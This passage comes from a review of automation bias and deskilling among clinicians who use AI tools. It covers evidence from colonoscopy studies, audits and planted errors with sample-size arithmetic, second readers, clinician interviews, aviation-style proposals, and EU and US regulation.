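The second study counts against this explanation, because its endoscopists also alternated between rooms with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies at one Japanese centre over three years and found no decline in unaided detection. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. But doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The matched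 groups of patients also weren't fully alike. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that the examinations without AI found 31 invasive cancers and those with AI found 16, which they attribute mainly to unmeasured differences between patients.

A large, lasting loss of skill looks less likely from the three studies together than from the Polish result alone. The studies don't rule out a smaller loss, or a temporary lapse when clinicians switch between working with and without AI.

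### What an institution can measure and change

Hospitals can check for themselves how well their staff catch errors by tracking how often staff accept AI output, auditing samples of it and planting test cases. They can also add a second reader or limit how much each person reviews. No published trial appears to have measured how any of these steps affects the number of AI errors that clinicians miss in routine care, so the case for them depends on reasoning and on evidence from simulations.

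#### Acceptance rates and audits

An acceptance rate is more useful when the hospital also knows how often the tool makes errors. Suppose an audit finds a serious error in 5% of AI drafts, and staff send 99% of drafts unchanged. Even if every draft they changed had a serious error, 4% of all drafts were sent with one, so staff missed at least 80% of the errors. If they had sent only 90% unchanged, this calculation would give no minimum, because they could have caught every error, though the inbox study is a reason not to assume they did.

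To measure the catch rate directly, the hospital has to keep both the AI's original draft and the signed version. Without knowing what the first reviewer did, an auditor checks the draft against the patient's record, then checks whether any errors found are still in the signed version. The auditor should also count correct passages that the reviewer made worse.

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors is slow when errors are rare. If 2% of drafts are faulty, an audit of 300 will turn up about six errors. If the reviewers caught three of them, the true catch rate could be from about 19% to 81%. Finding 100 errors would take around 5,000 drafts.

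Audits of unaided work face a similar problem. Van de Sande and colleagues propose tracking performance with and without AI as separate indicators. This requires clinicians to keep doing some work without AI, and some experts want to make a minimum amount mandatory. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, an audit would need more than 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period. A hospital could reach that number by pooling its endoscopists' results, but it could not judge one doctor this way within a few months.

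Local measurement can still change decisions. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a polyp-detecting AI for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without it. The unit did not keep the system. The unit already reports each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times and helps those with low rates.

#### How many planted errors are enough

Planted errors solve the problem of rarity because the hospital decides how many there are and knows the right answer to each. If reviewers catch a share *p* of them, the number *n* needed to estimate that share to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

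*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a catch rate of about 70%, this gives the following numbers.

| Planted errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points |
| 81 | ±10 points |
| 323 | ±5 points |

If 20 clinicians in a department each review 50 AI drafts a day, they review 1,000 in total. With a planted error in one draft in 200, each clinician would see one about every four working days. The department would reach 81 planted errors in a little over three working weeks and 323 in about 13.

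The formula treats every planted error as an independent test, so it gives too small a margin of error when the same people face many of them. After 13 weeks, each clinician will have seen about 16. If results from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, the 323 errors are only as informative as about 130 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to 8. Using the same few errors for everyone makes the estimate even less reliable, because it then depends on how hard those particular errors are to catch.

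Sixteen errors per person are also too few to rank staff. A clinician who catches 11 of them could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 86%. Comparing two periods takes more errors than measuring one. To detect a rise in its catch rate from 70% to 80% after introducing a new measure, a department needs about 290 planted errors before the change and about 290 after it.

Planted errors should include both wrong statements and omissions, as in failure training. They should also be rare, because reviewers who meet one every hour will search for them harder than they usually would, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

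Above all, no planted error may reach a patient. Staff can be tested outside the live system, and *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes an isolated platform for trying out AI tools for patient messages. Such a platform is safe, but everyone using it knows they are in a test. Putting fictitious patients into the normal queue is more realistic, but the software must block any reply, order or record before it leaves the reviewer's screen.

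#### Second readers

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors. In the inbox study, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If a second physician had independently missed two-thirds, about 44% of the faulty drafts would still have gotten past both.

Misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader misses 40% of the easier half of errors and 93% of the harder half. Each reader still misses about two-thirds overall, but 51% of errors now get past both readers. The benefit shrinks further if the second reader can see that a colleague has already approved the text. The experiment with two-person crews suggests that putting two people in front of the same screen may not help much either. A hospital should therefore have the second reader work separately and, where possible, from the scan or the patient's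 record before seeing the AI's output.

Reading everything twice would use up much of the time the AI is meant to save. A hospital could limit second readings to outputs where a missed error would do serious harm, or to a random sample, which would also serve as an audit.

#### Review load

If complacency comes from limited attention, the most direct response is to give reviewers less to review. The New York system generated drafts for all messages, including the 80% that received no reply. Unneeded drafts still take up space and attention. Producing drafts only on request, or only for messages likely to need an answer, would reduce the load without removing useful help.

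The time saved by AI drafts leaves little room for careful checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU replied about 20 seconds faster with an AI draft. If they spent an extra 30 seconds comparing each draft with the patient's record, the tool would no longer save time. A hospital that sets productivity targets that assume AI makes everyone faster is in effect asking staff to skip that comparison.

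No one knows how many drafts or scans a person can review properly in a day. In the copilot study, assistance seemed to help less when physicians had done more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could be chance. A hospital could look for its own limit by comparing the share of planted errors that staff catch early and late in a shift.

Random assignment is feasible in routine care too. The US Veterans Health Administration randomised its rollout of a polyp-detecting AI, with 42 facilities receiving the tool and 97 serving as controls. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. The study did not measure how often clinicians missed the AI's errors or how well they performed without it, although a quarter of the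 124 endoscopists surveyed worried about overreliance. A large hospital group could introduce second readers or a cap on review load at randomly chosen sites first, then compare how many planted errors staff catch at sites with and without the change.

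## What clinicians, expert bodies and regulators recommend

Hospitals that want to act before anyone runs such trials have to rely on advice from clinicians, professional groups and regulators. They can learn from it which measures people consider workable and which the law requires, but not whether those measures catch more errors. Some popular proposals have done poorly in experiments.

### What ophthalmologists thought of three measures

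In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied doctors who screen people with diabetes for eye damage at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark. Since 2018 the hospital has had an AI tool that looks for two early signs of damage, small bleeds and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The tool outlines them on each patient's ten photographs of the retina and colours each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many it finds.

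The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them work for about four hours each. When all of a patient's photographs were green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each photograph instead of about 15, saving roughly 100 seconds per patient. But green means only that the tool found neither of the two signs it looks for. One doctor recalled a green photograph that showed a large tumour, which the tool was never designed to detect. Another said the colours didn't matter to him, except that he went through all-green sets quickly. He was unsure what determined each colour.

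Bach and colleagues call this anchoring, but complacency could also explain why the doctors looked for only a third as long. The shorter look may be a sensible use of time, since many of these patients have healthy retinas, and the study did not measure whether the doctors missed anything as a result.

The researchers then built a prototype with three measures against anchoring and showed it to six ophthalmologists, five of whom had taken part in the interviews.

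| Measure | How it worked | What the doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the story first | The software hid the AI's results until the doctor had recorded an assessment. | Two doctors who used the colours for a quick overview objected to losing it. The other four were largely indifferent. |
| Decision justification | Doctors who found something abnormal had to write down why before seeing the AI's result. | It took extra effort and repeated what they already wrote in the patient's record. |
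| Consider the opposite | If the doctor found nothing but the AI did, the software displayed the AI's finding. | Four thought it would help most in catching missed details. Some felt that the AI was correcting them. |

Three of the six doctors expected the measures to make them more accurate but slower. The other three doubted that their diagnoses could get any better. The main objection was time, because the doctors have to finish each screening within an hour while the patient waits at the hospital. One supporter said this would be the best way to work if she had "all the time in the world".

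The two doctors who objected to hiding the colours also had the most to gain from it, because the other four mostly ignored the colours or looked at them last. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but if a hospital makes such a measure optional, the people who rely on the AI most may be the first to turn the measure off.

The most popular measure, "consider the opposite", mainly protects patients from the doctor's mistakes rather than the AI's, because it interrupts the doctor only when the AI has found something. If both had missed the tumour, the prototype would have displayed a message that the AI had also found no signs of damage, which could make the doctor more confident in the error.

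Bach and colleagues suggest using such measures periodically instead of constantly, which would address much of the objection about time. If hiding the colours adds 100 seconds for a patient with all-green photographs, hiding them for one in ten such patients adds an average of 10 seconds per patient. One of the doctors liked the idea of an occasional prompt to start thinking for himself again. All six thought the measures would suit inexperienced screeners, though experts may be more willing to recommend extra steps when other people have to do them.

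### Nurses and administrative staff

More recent interviews cover a wider range of staff but provide less detail about particular measures. For *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 people in China in late 2025, including ten nurses and nine physicians. None reported complete trust or complete distrust in AI. Several said they checked its answers against academic databases, and one said they follow the textbook if it disagrees with AI.

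This is encouraging, but several of the examples involve literature searches and academic questions, which a published source can settle. A nurse can't use a database to check whether an AI-written note matches what a patient said an hour ago. People may also check less than they report, or miss errors when they do check, as physicians did in the simulated inbox. Qiu and colleagues warn that careful habits may lapse on a busy ward.

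The interviewees asked for training, technical support, clear rules on liability and regular evaluation of the tools. One hoped that AI would write nursing notes so that staff would only have to review and edit them. That would save a lot of typing, but complacency develops when people review text that is usually fine.

Much less is known about administrative staff. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies of people and AI working together in health care, of which only 11 concerned administrative work and documentation. In all 11, a person had to review and sign off the AI's output, but only four measured the quality of that output against an external standard.

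Advice written for doctors may not suit non-clinical staff. The medical summariser in the London case could have coded a sample of letters without the AI, but a hospital or general practice can't expect them to notice that a diagnosis is medically implausible. Displaying the original letter beside the summary and making it hard to save the wrong version may be more useful for this work.

### Proposals borrowed from aviation

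The most detailed recommendations come from *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by clinicians with members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. They argue that aviation learned through hard experience how automation erodes skill and attention. They mention the "children of the magenta line", a senior pilot's name for younger colleagues who followed the coloured line on their displays and lacked the confidence to fly by hand. They argue that medicine should adopt aviation's remedies before it repeats the same mistakes.

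They make five proposals:

- Clinicians should do a minimum amount of work without AI, and hospitals should measure how well they do it.
- Trainees should reach basic competence before they get access to AI tools.
- Medical schools and professional bodies should agree on the minimum that clinicians need to know about AI.
- Clinicians should practise in simulations where the AI fails, and hospitals should consider unannounced breaks from AI.
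- Clinicians should understand a tool well enough in practical terms to know when to stop using it.

#### Unaided practice and its cost

Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. Ong and colleagues want an equivalent for clinicians, with hospitals using the results as a baseline for detecting decline. They point out that developers test AI tools against benchmarks all the time, whereas few clinicians face regular tests after their specialty exams. One exception is the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images.

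Their case for unaided practice relies partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, but two later studies did not reproduce its result. Even if long-term deskilling is small, a hospital can't know whether its own staff are keeping their skills unless they do some work unaided.

Unaided practice may harm some patients. The Veterans Health Administration's rollout suggests that a polyp-detecting AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 5 percentage points. If so, about five fewer patients will have an adenoma found in every 100 colonoscopies done without it. The risk is much lower for scans, because a radiologist can report a scan alone and then run the AI before the report goes out. The patient still benefits from both, and the hospital has a record of what the radiologist found unaided.

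#### Competence before AI

Ong and colleagues worry less that trainees will lose skills than that they will never acquire them. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) similarly argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. But Wu sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive tasks that AI can do reliably. Some skills in reading conventional X-rays became less important when CT and MRI arrived, and the same will probably happen with AI. Somebody therefore has to decide which skills trainees still need, as the term "basic competence" does not specify them.

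The evidence that early access to AI harms learning is mixed. Ong and colleagues cite research in which people learned less deeply with AI tools than when they found things out themselves. But the inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian colonoscopy study did not get significantly worse when the AI was removed. Competent people can still defer to AI, since practising alone first did not protect Vicente and Matute's participants.

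#### Simulated failures and surprise breaks

Ong and colleagues propose simulations that teach clinicians when to trust, question and override an AI. Clinicians would then discuss what they decided and why. Medicine has some precedents, such as eye surgeons who rehearse what to do if the gel inside the eye escapes during an operation, but these drills are mostly ad hoc.

When a hospital turns the AI off in a surprise break, it tests whether clinicians can still do the work unaided. Because they can see that the AI is off and know they have to search for themselves, a good result doesn't show that they would notice a wrong answer while it is on. Testing that requires a simulated failure, with planted errors.

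### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Ong and colleagues treat aviation as a source of principles, not a blueprint, and acknowledge several differences between it and health care. Aircraft are standardised, whereas patients vary biologically and make their own decisions. Well-funded central bodies oversee aviation safety, while oversight in health care is often fragmented.

Standardisation matters for checking as well as for treatment. Pilots regularly compare their altitude, fuel and time to destination with a flight plan calculated in advance. If the figures don't match, they know something is wrong, even if they had stopped paying attention a minute earlier. Clinicians rarely have an equivalent, because nobody knows the diagnosis before the examination. A first judgment recorded without the AI is perhaps the nearest substitute, but it is more likely to be wrong than a fuel calculation.

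Aviation automation and generative AI may differ most in their operating limits. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system above its certified maximum crosswind, and such systems give standard alerts when they reach their limits. An LLM will answer almost any question, including those on which it is unreliable, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can build comparable limits into generative AI. A hospital could still set some limits itself, for example by forbidding staff to use an imaging tool on children if nobody has tested it on them.

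Aviation also requires much more practice. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, an average of 16 hours a year. For a hospital department with 20 clinicians, that would come to 320 hours a year, about eight working weeks for one person. Airlines' simulators reproduce the aircraft their pilots fly, but a hospital may use a dozen AI tools from different vendors, and an update could change how any of them fails.

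All this practice has not eliminated complacency among pilots either. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines crew approaching San Francisco relied on the automatic throttle to control the aircraft's speed, without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft slowed too much to stay in the air and crashed. Ong and colleagues say that aviation's passenger death rates have halved every decade, but many things improved over the same period, so the trend is weak evidence for any one of the measures they want to borrow.

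### Five strategies from a pathology company

*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) offers pathologists a list that overlaps with the proposals from aviation but puts more emphasis on software design. Casu is the co-founder and chief medical officer of a company that sells AI software for pathology.

| Topic | Ong and colleagues | Casu |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Give practical reasons for an output, but avoid excessive detail that could create false trust. | Require explanations, such as heatmaps and confidence intervals. |
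| Order of work | Not among the five proposals. | Have pathologists record an assessment before they see the AI's. |
| Alerts | Not among the five proposals. | Label outputs "for review", show uncertainty and prompt users to verify when they disagree with the AI. |
| Training | Simulate AI failures and discuss them afterwards. | Practise on cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong. |
| Unaided work | Set a minimum amount and measure performance. | Maintain independent diagnostic skills, with no set amount. |
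| Monitoring | Track how often clinicians and the AI agree, and compare with unaided cases. | Review disagreements and find out who was right. |

The two lists differ most on explanations. Casu argues that people are less likely to accept a recommendation passively if they can see its reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues found that heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, which fits Ong and colleagues' caution better. Casu is more careful about the order of work, which he calls a "plausible strategy". He also writes that better alert design can materially reduce uncritical acceptance, but cites no trial of the labels he proposes.

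Both lists have a weakness in how they would monitor complacency. Agreement rates alone can't show whether the tool is accurate or clinicians are trusting it too readily. Casu's approach is better because it involves checking who was right, but reviewing only disagreements misses the cases in which the clinician accepted an AI error. In the Guangzhou lung trial, the pathologists' diagnoses matched the AI's in 93 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, so a review of final disagreements would have found at most 27 of its errors. To detect the errors that clinicians accept, a hospital also has to audit a sample of cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed.

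Research findings can change when they are repeated in professional advice, as happened with Casu's main statistic. He writes that wrong AI advice overturned 7% of the answers that pathologists had initially got right, and says this represents "real patients receiving wrong answers". The figure comes from an online experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which nobody's diagnosis was at stake. It is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, not only of those that were initially right.

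Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, recommends adding "cognitive friction" only at high-risk steps. An AI agent would prepare low-risk, routine work for a clinician to review, with links to the source of each item. The links should make errors easier to find, which the maze experiments suggest is worthwhile. Adding friction only at high-risk steps would be less annoying than a pause on every case, but it would leave most of the work without a pause. An error in a supposedly low-risk step, such as copying a drug name into a note, could still do serious harm.

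### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Providers must enable those overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal.

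This requirement is about awareness and includes no specific measure. A provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the user manual or a well-tested confidence signal, which would probably have very different effects. Awareness is also a weak safeguard by itself, as Vicente and Matute found with people who knew that the AI made mistakes.

Article 14 contains a more concrete rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not prescribe a specific check for medical AI. This may have been reasonable, since having two people check every scan would be very expensive.

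In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. They also argue that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor can warn a radiologist about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans she has to report that day.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in amendments that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI medical devices, including software for imaging and clinical decision support, count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them. For systems built into regulated products, the rules will now apply from 2 August 2028, according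 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The industry association MedTech Europe confirms in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that this group includes medical technologies.

Even after that date, Article 14 may not apply in every hospital. An AI scribe that doesn't qualify as a medical device would not be classed as high-risk by this route. The European Commission has also proposed changing the medical device rules so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

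The same amendments also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support its development. The stated reason is that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. Hospitals must still take such measures, but the duty doesn't specify practice with AI errors, and the 20-hour course in Pakistan suggests that general AI training may not be enough.

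#### The United States

US law puts more emphasis on whether clinicians can check the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on how developers can meet this condition. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption.

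This is more specific than a duty to enable awareness, because it covers what the software has to make available. But it requires only that clinicians can review the basis, not that they do. Even reviewing it may not be enough, because the dermatology physicians checked the LLM's sources and plausible ones still often misled them.

The FDA has also published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Strong and colleagues note that one of them focuses on the performance of the human-AI team. Testing the team would reveal more about complacency than testing the software alone, if the test includes enough cases where the AI is wrong.

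The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025. It covers governance, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, and education and training. These are mainly tasks for the institution, and each hospital still has to decide how a doctor with a full inbox should check an AI draft.

### Recommendations without evidence of effect

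*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026) examined how ten earlier reviews dealt with cognitive bias in people who use AI. Six of the ten were about health care. Four recommended education or training, three recommended regulation, governance or ethical guidelines, and two recommended keeping a human in the loop. The reviews generally presented these measures as principles and rarely brought together evidence on whether they worked.

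Automation bias arises when a human is already in the loop, so keeping one there does not by itself correct it. Human oversight can prevent harm only if the person catches errors, and the other measures exist because people often miss them.

The finding describes only ten reviews. None was a systematic review, and Jacomuzzi and colleagues did not assess their quality. Nor did they search the main databases of computer science conferences, where researchers publish many experiments on how people use AI. They cite Buçinca and colleagues' nutrition experiment as proof that tests of countermeasures exist. They ask future reviewers to distinguish measures that have evidence behind them from those that have only been recommended, and to report when a measure works and what side effects it has.
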